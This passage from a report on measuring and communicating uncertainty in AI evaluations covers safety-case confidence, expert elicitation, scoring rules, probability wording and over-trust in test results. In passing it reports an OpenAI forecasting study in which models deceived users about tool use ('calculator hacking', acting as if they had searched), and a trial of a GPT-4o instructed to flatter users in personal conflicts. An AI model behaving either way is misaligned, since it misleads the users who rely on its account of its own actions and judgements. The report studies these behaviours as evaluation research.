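where *P* is confidence in the argument. Suppose the retailer is 90% confident in a safety case that puts serious errors at 1 in 10,000 requests, and thinks the rate would be 1% if the case were wrong. The overall rate is then about 0.11%, or 11 serious errors in a month with 10,000 requests, instead of the one that the safety case predicts. Ten of the 11 come from the possibility that the argument is mistaken.

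No one has shown that these calculations work in practice. In a NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway found little evidence that any proposed technique would give trustworthy results. Supporters usually offered an example with a plausible answer, not an experiment or a comparison with past systems. Graydon and Holloway also showed how the layout of an argument can change the calculated confidence. A method that averages two claims held at 95% and 50% gives 72.5%. Splitting the stronger claim into ten parts, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9% without any new evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that this example is contrived, since each part would deserve less confidence than the whole, and that reviewers should have rejected an argument with such a weak claim before calculating anything. Their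 reply answers the example, but their own method still has no track record.

### Asking experts when there is little data

Some parts of a safety case are not backed by any test, such as how much a model would improve a criminal's chance of carrying out a ransomware attack. Researchers can ask experts, but experts influence one another and are often overconfident. Structured methods are designed to limit both problems. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces these methods to the Delphi method of 1963, in which experts answer repeatedly and see anonymous feedback between rounds. In 1991, Cooke added weights that give more influence to experts who do better on questions with known answers.

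*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a method called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) to collect expert estimates. Experts first make estimates alone, then discuss them as a group and revise them. The researchers combine only the revised estimates.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts used this method to estimate how risks would change if a model could solve benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each quantity, they gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two extremes. Letting experts choose this confidence level reduces the overconfidence that appears when a researcher asks for a fixed range, such as 95%. The work is slow, since one ransomware model with ten risk factors and five levels of difficulty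 needed 50 sets of answers from each expert. The nine were a convenience sample, meaning people the researchers could easily reach, and another nine might have answered differently.

Language models can replace the panel at little cost. Barrett and colleagues propose this partly because others could rerun the procedure and read the models' reasoning. But a repeatable estimate can still be wrong, and several copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes. *Scalable Delphi* cites an earlier study in which models' ratings of future scenarios correlated only moderately with people's.

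### Scoring stated probabilities

The way to find out whether any of these methods produces good probabilities is to compare them with what happens. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Consider again the two assessors who advised buyers on 100 products, of which 80 did what the buyers needed. The first said "80%" every time, and scores

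(80 × 0.2² + 20 × 0.8²)/100 = 0.16.

The second said "95%" about 80 products, of which 76 worked out, and "20%" about the other 20, of which four did. The score is

(76 × 0.05² + 4 × 0.95² + 4 × 0.8² + 16 × 0.2²)/100 = 0.07.

The Brier score therefore rewards telling good products from bad ones, as well as calibration.

Assessors cannot expect to improve their Brier score by misstating their confidence. If someone believes a claim has probability *p* but reports *r*, the expected score is (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *r* = *p*. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. The logarithmic score, which is −log of the probability given to what happened, is also proper and suits rare events better. If a disaster occurs, forecasts of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 get almost the same Brier score (0.98 and 1.00), but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2.

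To build a record worth checking, an evaluator has to write down each claim, its probability, the date by which it will resolve and who will decide the outcome, all before the outcome is known. The record also has to be fairly long, because someone whose "90%" claims come true only 80% of the time still has about a one in five chance of getting at least 18 out of 20 right. Claims that never resolve can distort the record. For example, if a developer cancels a release because of a worrying prediction, nobody learns whether the prediction was correct.

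### OpenAI's predictions for GPT-5.4

OpenAI published an unusually detailed check of this kind in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. A grading model then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, such as producing hateful content or deceiving users about tools. The share of replies with each kind became the predicted rate for the new model after release. The same grading model would then measure the actual rate.

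The main test was on GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. The researchers publicly registered their predictions and scoring rule before the release. They revised the predictions in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

Across this model and two earlier ones that the team analysed retrospectively, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The correlation probably overstates how well the method predicts, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, and a forecast that repeated the previous model's rates would reproduce much of that pattern.

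Williams and colleagues tested that simple forecast too. Their method did better in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but its average logarithmic score was no better. It was more useful where behaviour had changed, doing better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It also scored better on average than forecasts based on OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected an error in the forecasts based on those tests, which reduced their method's advantage, and they do not treat the corrected comparison as confirmed.

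The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The team attributes most of its largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product. It estimates that without those differences the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, and says it has since fixed what it suspects was the main cause.

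Even a miss this large is useful, because a buyer or regulator who saw the record would know that the method's next prediction is probably accurate to within a factor of about five but could be much further off. A pass rate with no later check gives no such information. But the graders judged both the predictions and the outcomes, so any misbehaviour they cannot recognise would be missing from both.

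### Numbers for events that have never happened

Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. For the harms that worry regulators most, there may be no failures to count before release and, hopefully, none afterwards. Critics argue that putting numbers on such risks creates false precision. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the space shuttle Challenger, whose managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk while engineers had serious concerns about how the seals would behave in the cold. They also accept that vague words have contributed to disasters, so avoiding numbers is not necessarily safer.

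Scoring does little to expose a wrong estimate when the event is rare. Suppose one developer puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100 and another puts it at 1 in 10,000. Ten years without a catastrophe would be 90% likely even if the first were right, so that record would hardly favour either estimate. Some published figures also have no stated basis. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents a safety case whose main claim includes a target of 1 in 10,000. The paper lists the target's lack of a derivation or an assessment of confidence among the case's unresolved doubts.

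Reporting a range is a partial solution. If experts' estimates run from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, reporting only 1 in 10,000 hides that the evidence does not settle the matter. Stating assumptions separately also helps, because a reader can then dispute one without discarding the rest. The retailer's estimate of 69% to 89% is a range with its assumptions stated separately, so anyone who thinks the test is only 50% likely to resemble real use can recalculate it as 43% to 93%.

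Another reply is to make claims about a shorter period. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that a new type of aircraft may make only about 1,000 test flights before certification, far too few to predict safety over the hundreds of millions of flights it may eventually make. Regulators can instead ask for confidence in the first six months, when few of the aircraft are in service. If those months pass without a failure, the larger record supports a claim about the next six months, when more of the aircraft will be flying.

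An evaluation of the refund agent could start the same way. With a uniform prior, 200 test cases without a serious error give an 80% chance of no serious errors in the next 50 requests (201/251), if those requests resemble the test. Staff could check all 50 by hand within days. If they find no serious errors, the chance for the following 50 rises to 83%. An evaluator who makes such claims about many products will soon have a record that others can score.

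This works because the retailer can afford a wrong payment in the first batch. A developer cannot learn the risk of a catastrophe by waiting to see whether one happens, but it can make predictions about events that would have to come first, such as how often testers will get past a safeguard in the next month. A good record on those predictions would support some of the numbers in its estimate, but it would not show that the developer had thought of every way the catastrophe could happen.

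## Which words, numbers and graphics are understood as intended?

An evaluator can state well-calibrated probabilities and still mislead a buyer who interprets them differently. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 2% chance that the refund agent will make a large wrong payment in its first week, and calls such a payment "unlikely". A retailer who takes "unlikely" to mean about 20% will prepare for a risk ten times larger than the evaluator meant.

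In *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021) reviewed 33 studies of how people without medical training understand words for health risks. On average, people took "unlikely" to mean about 18%, but individual answers ran from 0% to 85%. "Rare" averaged 10%, with answers from 0% to 80%. European guidelines for drug labels reserve "rare" for side effects that occur in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 people, so the average answer was at least 100 times too high by that standard.

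In a survey published by the CIA, 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers largely agreed on what "likely" and "probable" mean, but not on what "possible" means.

### Fixed scales

Some organisations give each word a numerical range, and the table shows three of these scales. The first is from *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). The IPCC is the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The second is from ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) for US intelligence agencies, and the third is from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

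| IPCC | US intelligence | UK intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain: 99–100% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% to under 100% |
| Very likely: 90–100% | Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% |
| Likely: 66–100% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: 55–75% |
| About as likely as not: 33–66% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to under 50% |
| Unlikely: 0–33% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% |
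| Very unlikely: 0–10% | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0% to 5% |

The scales use different terms for the same probability. A 40% chance is "about as likely as not" for the IPCC, "unlikely" for a US analyst and a "realistic possibility" for a British one. The scales are also too coarse for rare errors. The British scale uses "remote chance" for both 4% and one in a million. For a retailer with 10,000 refund requests a month, a 4% chance of a large wrong payment on each request means 400 a month, while a one-in-a-million chance means about one every eight years.

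In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested whether readers follow the US scale. They showed 924 people eight sentences from US intelligence reports and asked for the lowest, highest and best estimate of the probability each writer meant. They scored each answer by dividing the overlap between the reader's range and the official one by the total span of the two. For example, if a reader answered 1–15% where the scale gives 5–20%, the ranges overlapped by 10 points out of a total span of 19, for a score of 53%.

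Readers who saw only the words had an average overlap of 32%. Adding a link to the scale raised this to only 39%, and a pop-up with the range raised it to only 40%, partly because more than half of these readers never opened the link or pop-up. Printing the range in brackets after the word raised it to 66%, though 18% of best estimates still fell outside the printed range.

Writers may ignore the scales too. A former US analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments recalls in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* that only a tiny percentage used the official framework. The analyst proposes four broader bands instead of seven. Analysts might use those more often, but readers would learn even less from each word.

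### The case for numbers

Dhami and Mandel (2022) reviewed the research in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* and concluded that precise numbers are better than words when a decision matters. People average and multiply probabilities more accurately when they see them as numbers. Numbers can also describe rare events, and people can check them against outcomes. To calculate a Brier score for "unlikely", someone would first have to decide what probability it meant. Most people also preferred numbers, either alone or with words, in 10 of the 12 samples that Andreadis and colleagues found on the subject.

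A common objection to using numbers is that people who are bad with them need words. Dhami and Mandel reply that these people also interpret words less consistently. The UK government objects instead that most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would look too precise. This objection has some merit, since *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* notes that people's intuitive numerical probabilities tend to be overconfident. But writing "very likely" instead does not correct an analyst's overconfidence, and it makes the error harder to detect. Rounding to "about 60%" is a better way to avoid false precision.

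The evidence is less clear on whether a number should have a word beside it. Wintle and colleagues showed that a word with a range is better than the word alone, but they did not test the range alone. Dhami and Mandel cite a study in which patients who read "common" with a figure gave higher estimates of side effects than patients who read only the figure. An evaluator who has a number can usually leave the word out.

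### How "unlikely" suggests disagreement

Two phrases can convey the same probability but give readers different impressions of the experts who use them. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) ran eight experiments with 4,150 people for *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*. In one, 481 UK residents read forecasts that described an outcome as either "unlikely" or "a small possibility". They took both phrases to mean roughly 20%. But 48% of those who read "unlikely" thought the scientist was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22% of those who read "a small possibility". When asked which sea level rise fitted the phrase, 60% of the "unlikely" group chose a value that no climate model in the accompanying chart had produced, compared with 11% of the other group.

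Juanchich and colleagues suggest that this comes from ordinary conversation, where people often say "unlikely" to contradict someone who sounds too sure. In another experiment, 802 people read an IPCC forecast about global warming reaching 3°C and estimated how many of 100 scientists would agree with it.

| Wording | Average estimate of scientists who agree |
|---|---|
| It is unlikely that warming will reach 3°C | 42 |
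| It is likely that warming will not reach 3°C | 40 |
| There is a small probability that it will | 59 |
| There is a 10–33% probability that it will | 62 |

The wording did not significantly change how concerned these readers were. In a later experiment, the effect on perceived agreement was small or absent when the forecast was more extreme than participants themselves expected. These experiments used climate forecasts, and Juanchich and colleagues accept that policy-makers may react differently from the public.

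If the effect carries over to AI, "serious errors are unlikely" could make a buyer wrongly suspect that the evaluators disagree. "There is a small chance of serious errors" avoids this but is not neutral. Dhami and Mandel report that positive wording of climate risks leads people to take more precautions, including unnecessary ones. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to consider stating a risk both ways, such as the chance of dying and the chance of surviving. For the refund agent, that means reporting both the 196 passes and the four failures.

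### A second scale for the evidence

IPCC authors also rate the evidence behind each finding as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings into a level of confidence from "very low" to "very high". Mastrandrea and colleagues warn readers not to interpret this level as a probability. IPCC authors generally state a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high. With weaker evidence, they give the confidence level or just the two ratings.

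The two scales correspond to direct and indirect uncertainty, and an AI evaluation has to report both. But the IPCC's rules suit a field with many independent studies, and the retailer has only one test, from the vendor. With no other results to compare it to, the retailer can't rate agreement, which is half of the confidence rating. The rules also usually omit the probability when evidence is limited, but the retailer still has to decide whether to buy the agent and could use a number if it knew what the number was based on.

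The UK government's version fits better. Analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering their information, how rigorously they analysed it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. For the refund agent, changeability would include how soon a model update could make the result out of date. Analysts then add a short statement of the main source of doubt and, where appropriate, how to reduce it.

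Readers easily confuse likelihood with confidence. A 2019 paper from the US National Intelligence University describes senior officials who were puzzled by sentences that contained both. ODNI has banned such sentences since 2015, but the paper reports that the confusion continued. Its example of a nonsensical judgement is one in which analysts say with low confidence that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow. If the evidence is that weak, the probability should be less extreme.

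An evaluator has to specify which doubts a probability already accounts for. The retailer's estimate of a 69% to 89% probability that serious errors affect fewer than 1% of requests already allows for the possibility that the test does not resemble real use, so a reader who also saw "low confidence" might discount it again for the same reason. "Evidence quality" would be a clearer name for that rating, because "confidence" already has a different meaning in "95% confidence interval".

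### Percentages and counts

Readers can see the size of the test from "four failures in 200" but not from "2%". Counts can also make it easier to combine rates. In a 1998 experiment by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer, 48 doctors estimated how likely a patient with a positive test was to have the disease. They were right 10% of the time when they were given probabilities and 46% when they were given counts of patients. Similarly, "5% of responses are wrong and the grader rejects 40% of those" is harder to understand than "10 of the 200 responses were wrong, and the grader caught four of them".

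Counts can mislead when the totals differ. In a 1997 study by Yamagishi, people rated a cancer that kills 1,286 out of 10,000 people as riskier than one that kills 24.14 out of 100. A buyer might likewise think that 15 failures in 1,000 (1.5%) is worse than four in 200 (2%). A report that compares products should give percentages as well as counts.

### Misreading a range

Even researchers misunderstand confidence intervals. In 2014, Hoekstra and colleagues asked 120 researchers and 442 students in psychology to judge six statements about a confidence interval. All six were false, but both groups accepted more than three on average.

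People often misread a 95% confidence interval as a credible interval. This does little harm for the refund agent, because a uniform prior gives a credible interval almost identical to the Wilson interval of 95.0% to 99.2%. Reading the interval as a forecast of weekly results is a worse mistake. In a week with 50 requests, an agent with a true pass rate of 98% would score 94% or lower about 8% of the time by chance.

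Readers also differ on which values within a range are most likely. Dhami and Mandel report that some favour the middle, some think all values are equally likely, and a few favour the ends. Others base their decision on one end alone. A reader who assumes the middle is the best estimate would take the agent's interval to mean 97.1%, so an evaluator should always print the 98% beside it. A range can also delay decisions. In one study, nearly half of the participants who saw a range waited for more information, even though they also had a best estimate and waiting was expensive.

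### Error bars and their alternatives

According to Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, most AI developers who draw error bars show one standard error on each side of the score. For the refund agent, such a bar would run from 97.0% to 99.0%, less than half the width of the 95% interval. These bars contain the true value only about 68% of the time, but Arawjo argues that readers treat them as nearly certain to contain it. Labels often don't make clear what the bars show. Scale AI's leaderboard calls its bars only a "range", while METR clearly labels the 95% intervals on its chart of the length of tasks AI models can complete.

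Standard-error bars can also make one agent's lead look clearer than it is. Arawjo opens with a chart in which GPT-5.5 seems to lead until 95% intervals show an overlap. If two equally good agents take separate tests and their scores have equal standard errors, their standard-error bars will fail to overlap about 16% of the time. For 95% bars, the figure is only about 0.6%, so readers who wait for a gap between the bars will miss real differences. Plotting the difference between the two scores, with its own interval, avoids both problems.

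Bars can also distort how people see a single score. Arawjo describes 2014 experiments by Correll and Gleicher, which found that people think values inside a solid bar are more likely than values just above it. People also treat the end of an error bar as a sharp boundary between possible and impossible values. Readers drew more accurate conclusions from gradient plots, where a solid block covers the 95% interval and the colour fades beyond it. Arawjo proposes a version for AI evaluations that fades through the 99% and 99.9% intervals, but does not report testing it on readers.

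Dot plots let readers count possibilities. For the refund agent, an evaluator could start from a uniform prior and draw 20 dots, each representing 5% of the probability for the true pass rate. Two dots would fall below 96%, so a retailer that requires at least 96% could see a roughly one in ten chance that the agent falls short. In a 2016 experiment on predicted bus arrivals, Kay and colleagues found that people's probability estimates varied somewhat less with dot plots than with smooth curves.

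### Four ways to report the refund agent

A bare score, such as "98% accurate, no serious errors", is easy to remember and accurate as a record of the test. But it omits the size of the test, and a buyer could easily take "no serious errors" as a guarantee.

A hedged statement such as "The agent is very likely to handle a refund correctly, and serious errors are unlikely" conveys some doubt and is easy to say in a meeting. But on the US scale, "very likely" means 80–95%, which is below the agent's actual score. A reader who takes "unlikely" to mean 18%, the average in the health studies, would expect far more serious errors than the test's upper bound of 1.5%.

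The result can be reported as a **number with a range**: "The agent handled 196 of 200 test requests acceptably (98%, with a 95% confidence interval of 95.0% to 99.2%). It made no large wrong payments, but the test does not rule out a rate of up to about 1.5%." The retailer can compare these figures with its own requirements and work out what they mean for 10,000 requests a month. The sentences take more effort to read, and their precision may lead readers to think that the ranges cover every source of error.

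An evaluator can report the quality of the evidence along with the number and its range. For example, the evaluator could add: "These ranges cover only chance in the selection of cases. The vendor wrote the cases, a language model graded them, and nobody has tried the agent on this retailer's customers. A trial on last year's requests would show whether the result carries over." The retailer then knows which doubts remain and how to reduce one of them. The disadvantage is length, because someone who shortens the report for an executive will probably cut the last few sentences first. Putting the main caveat at the beginning makes it harder to cut: "In a test written by the vendor and graded by a language model, the agent handled 196 of 200 requests acceptably."

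## When does a good result produce too much trust?

Suppose the retailer reads that the refund agent handled 196 of 200 test requests acceptably, buys the agent, and lets it pay out any amount without human checks. The report was accurate, but the retailer trusts the agent more than the evidence warrants.

Small changes in wording can produce too much trust. When "handled 196 of 200 test requests" becomes "98% accurate" in an email, readers start to treat the figure as a fixed property of the product, although it would change with different customers or a different refund policy. People can also read too much into a pass. If the retailer's technical staff reject any product that scores below 95%, a pass only means that the agent is worth considering. But a manager who sees "passed" on a slide may take it as approval to remove the human checks, even though the test didn't cover what happens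 without them.

People also apply results to uses the test did not cover, as Workado's customers did when they ran marketing text through a detector built for academic writing. VentureBeat's *Confidence, uncertainty, and trust in AI affect how humans make decisions* describes an older medical example, an eye-screening system that Google intended to give results within 10 minutes and with more than 90% accuracy. In the first six months at nearly a dozen clinics in Thailand, 21% of images did not meet the system's quality standard, partly because of poor lighting. Accuracy on high-quality images was a poor guide to how the system would perform in those clinics.

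Seals of approval can also produce too much trust. *Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) cites Houston and Taylor's 1999 study of WebTrust, a seal for shopping websites. The seal covered a site's business and security practices, but it led consumers to expect better products.

Researchers distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. The same person can do both. Suppose two clerks each review the same 200 decisions by the refund agent, four of which are wrong. The first clerk approves them all and so over-relies on the agent four times. The second catches one of the wrong decisions but also overturns ten correct ones, and so over-relies three times and under-relies ten times.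 Both clerks might report the same level of trust in the agent on a survey.

### A machine that is right half the time

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019) tested how stating a machine's accuracy affects people who receive its advice. Online workers, in groups of 80, each judged whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or invented and earned a bonus for every correct answer. The machine was a simple classifier based on which words a review contained, and it was right about 87% of the time.

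Without help, participants were right 51.1% of the time, about the same as guessing. Seeing the machine's answers raised this to 61.9%, and being told the machine was about 87% accurate raised it to 74.6%. If anything, these participants relied on the machine too little, because they could have scored about 87% by following every answer.

Lai and Tan then showed other groups the same answers but falsely stated the machine's accuracy as 70%, 60% or 50%. People followed the machine only slightly less often as the stated accuracy fell. Even those who read "50%" followed it more often than people who saw no figure, although with only two possible answers, a machine that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss. When the researchers added that 50% meant "correct 5 out of 10 times", the share of answers that people followed dropped by about 10%, to roughly the level of the group that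 saw no figure.

These participants' own judgements were no better than a coin toss, so following one would hardly have reduced their accuracy. That doesn't explain why they followed the machine more when shown an unflattering figure than when shown none. Lai and Tan suggest that people find it hard to interpret numbers and act on them. They also found that highlighting randomly chosen words in the reviews made people follow the machine more often, so a number may also make advice look more credible simply by adding detail.

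Later research qualifies these findings. In an experiment on deceptive reviews, reported in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), guidelines and a statement of accuracy did not significantly increase trust. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy…* (2023), He, Buijsman and Gadiraju found that familiar analogies could make a stated accuracy easier to understand, but that better understanding did not necessarily lead people to rely on the system more appropriately.

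### Seeing the machine succeed or fail

A buyer who tries a product can soon judge it by their own experience as well as by the vendor's figure. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) studied how people combine the two. They asked 1,994 online workers to predict whether people at speed dating events wanted to see their dates again. Participants made a prediction, saw the model's, and could then change their own. Some read that the model's accuracy in earlier tests was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, and others read nothing about its accuracy. All saw the same model predictions.

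At first, people who had read a stated accuracy of 90% or 95% followed the model more often than the rest. Those who had read 60% or 70% followed it about as often as those who had read no figure, which conflicts with Lai and Tan's result for low figures. It is hard to tell what caused the conflict, because the tasks were different and Yin and colleagues' participants also had to answer before they saw the model's answer.

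Halfway through the experiment, participants learned that the model had been right in 80% of the first 20 cases. The stated accuracy then mattered much less, explaining 0.7% of the variation in how often people agreed with the model, down from 3.6%. Even people who had been told the model was 90% or 95% accurate agreed with it more often after learning that it had scored only 80%. Yin and colleagues think participants were comparing the model with themselves, since only 3.4% of them had done as well as the model.

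In a second experiment, with 757 people, the model was right in only 55% of the first 20 cases for some participants. Once they knew this, whether they had originally read 60% or 90% no longer made a significant difference. In a third experiment, with 1,042 people, a wider gap between the stated figures, 50% against 90%, still mattered.

Participants gave a lot of weight to very few cases. A score of 16 out of 20 has a Wilson interval of about 58% to 92%, which includes three of the four stated accuracies. The stated accuracies came from tests on 500 cases. A retailer could make the same mistake after a successful demonstration of the refund agent. An agent with a true pass rate of 95% has a 36% chance of handling 20 independent requests without a failure, and a vendor who chooses the requests can make a perfect demonstration much more likely. One advantage of the retailer's own trial over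 the vendor's larger test is that the requests come from the retailer's customers.

How accurate a system seems also depends on which mistakes it makes. Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, showed 225 people the output of fictional classifiers that sorted sentences about laptops and jackets. Three of the classifiers were 73% accurate but got different sentences wrong. People rated a classifier as less accurate when it failed on sentences they found easy than when it failed on sentences nobody could classify with certainty. A refund agent that makes plausible mistakes could therefore earn more trust than one that makes the same number of obvious mistakes, even if the plausible ones cost more.

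The systems in these experiments were simple classifiers that made one prediction at a time. Unlike current language models, they could not write a persuasive defence of a wrong answer.

### Certificates and seals

A certificate from an independent body might seem more likely to cause over-trust than a percentage. Tausch and colleagues tested this by asking 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much of it to let an adviser invest. For some, the adviser was a human with a certificate. For the others, it was an AI system presented with either no information about its quality, a certificate from TÜV (a German inspection body known for checking cars), or a statement that a mathematical proof had shown it to work correctly.

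| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no information | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

The differences in trust and investment between the three AI advisers were not statistically significant. People felt they had a clearer idea of how the verified adviser worked than of the one without any information, but the study did not check whether they understood it better.

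Half the participants then read that their investment had gained 10% a year over five imaginary years, and the other half read that it had lost 3% a year. Those who read about a gain trusted the adviser far more, by 1.25 standard deviations. The text named market conditions as one reason for the result, so participants appear to have given the adviser credit or blame for something partly outside its control.

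This does not show that certificates are harmless. Nobody's own money was at stake, and the descriptions of the certified and verified advisers included their limits. For example, the text about the TÜV certificate said that the certificate did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly. A logo on a vendor's website without such a caveat might have a larger effect.

Reactions also depend on who issues a seal. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not affect trust in an AI system, but trust rose among people who trusted the issuer. Participants most wanted formal verification, although its seals were the ones they understood least. In *How to Certify AI* (Kahdan, Stead and Salge, 2024), the choice of certifying organisation contributed most to how trustworthy a system seemed, and self-certification contributed almost nothing. A seal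 from a respected organisation could therefore create more trust than one from the vendor, even if both had run the same 200 cases.

A single word can also affect attitudes. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" did not significantly change their judgements of specific situations, but it made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent, a quality that accuracy tests don't measure.

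The evidence on whether labels raise trust is mixed. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which AI labels did raise trust, alongside Wischnewski and colleagues' result. One proposed explanation is that labels help most when a product seems moderately trustworthy, and add little if people already trust it or strongly distrust it.

Labels can also mislead people without making them more trusting overall. Fischer and colleagues interviewed 16 people, most of whom worked with AI, about labels modelled on the European Union's energy ratings. The labels graded image-recognition models on properties such as accuracy, power use and robustness. One software developer liked that the label helped him "land on a decision immediately". Another interviewee thought robustness meant that a model rarely hallucinates, but the rating measured how well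 the model performed on deliberately altered images. Someone who made that mistake could choose a model for a strength the label didn't measure. The interviewees had volunteered for a study of AI labels, and five had worked with at least one of the researchers, so they may have liked the labels more than other buyers would.

### Warnings that change opinions

A warning might reduce the excess trust that a good result or a seal can create. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings with 2,610 people. Each person talked to a version of GPT-4o about a real personal conflict. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as justified. One group saw no label, and the others each saw one of three banners. The first stated that the chatbot was AI, the second added that it might agree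 with them when they were wrong, and the third added that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The plain statement that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and made the chatbot seem slightly less objective. Neither warning significantly changed how strongly people believed they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

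The trial is less conclusive about influence than its title suggests. For both of the stronger warnings, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on how far people thought they were in the right included a reduction of about 0.2 standard deviations, as large as any measured effect on trust. So the warnings might have reduced the chatbot's influence by a similar amount without the trial detecting it. The warnings were also about flattery, not error rates. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether a label such as "may make mistakes" has the same weakness, but they did not test one.

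The trial shows why researchers should measure what people do as well as what they think. A retailer could read that the vendor wrote all the test cases, think less of the result, and still set the same refund limit.

Changing how people work with a system may do more than a warning to prevent too much trust. Yin and colleagues suggest asking people to make their own predictions before using a model, so that they can compare its performance with theirs. In the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people relied on AI more appropriately when they got second opinions or had to think about a problem before accepting the system's answer, which is called "cognitive forcing". The retailer's clerks could do this by writing down their own decision on a sample of requests before seeing the agent's. Explanations of the AI's advice were less dependable, and studies have often found that they increase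 over-reliance.

### Executives and regulators

Most of this evidence comes from people with no professional stake in the decision. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, of which 20 used lay people or crowd workers and seven used simulated AI systems. In about half of the studies, the researchers acknowledged that the participants or tasks limited their conclusions.

Executives and regulators have some protection against over-trust because, unlike online workers, they can ask specialists to read the full report, demand the test cases and delay a decision. Tausch and colleagues suggest that professional buyers might make better use of formal verification than the study's participants did, and call for research on such buyers. Higher stakes could also make people more careful. In Yin and colleagues' first experiment, a bonus of ten cents per correct prediction made no significant difference,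 but they warn that this result may not apply to a doctor making life-or-death decisions.

Expertise does not fully protect against too much trust, though. The psychology researchers who misread confidence intervals in Hoekstra's study had professional training. Senior decision makers also often see only a summary, without the details that would help them judge it, and they may already want a particular answer. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) cites research on the harm that can result when people over-trust algorithmic recommendations that agree with their existing biases. An executive who has promised to cut costs could be similarly uncritical of a good score for the refund agent.

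The decisions differ too. Participants in these experiments accepted or rejected one answer at a time, and many soon learned how well the system was doing. An executive who approves the refund agent makes one decision that covers thousands of requests, and may not hear about wrong payments until months later. Experience did the most to correct a misleading figure in Yin and colleagues' experiments, but the executive would get that experience only after the agent had made the payments.

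A more relevant experiment would give professional buyers the same 200-case result in different forms, such as a bare score, a certificate or a full report, then ask them how large a refund the agent should be able to pay without human approval. This would reveal any over-trust in the limits they set, which a survey question about trust could miss.

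## Does admitting uncertainty make people dismiss a result?

An evaluator who reports a range and explains its weaknesses risks dismissal rather than over-trust. Readers dismiss a result when they give it less weight than it deserves, often because the evaluator stated it with uncertainty. If the retailer's executive reads a page of doubts about the refund agent and then ignores the test altogether, careful reporting has made the decision worse.

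### The case for sounding certain

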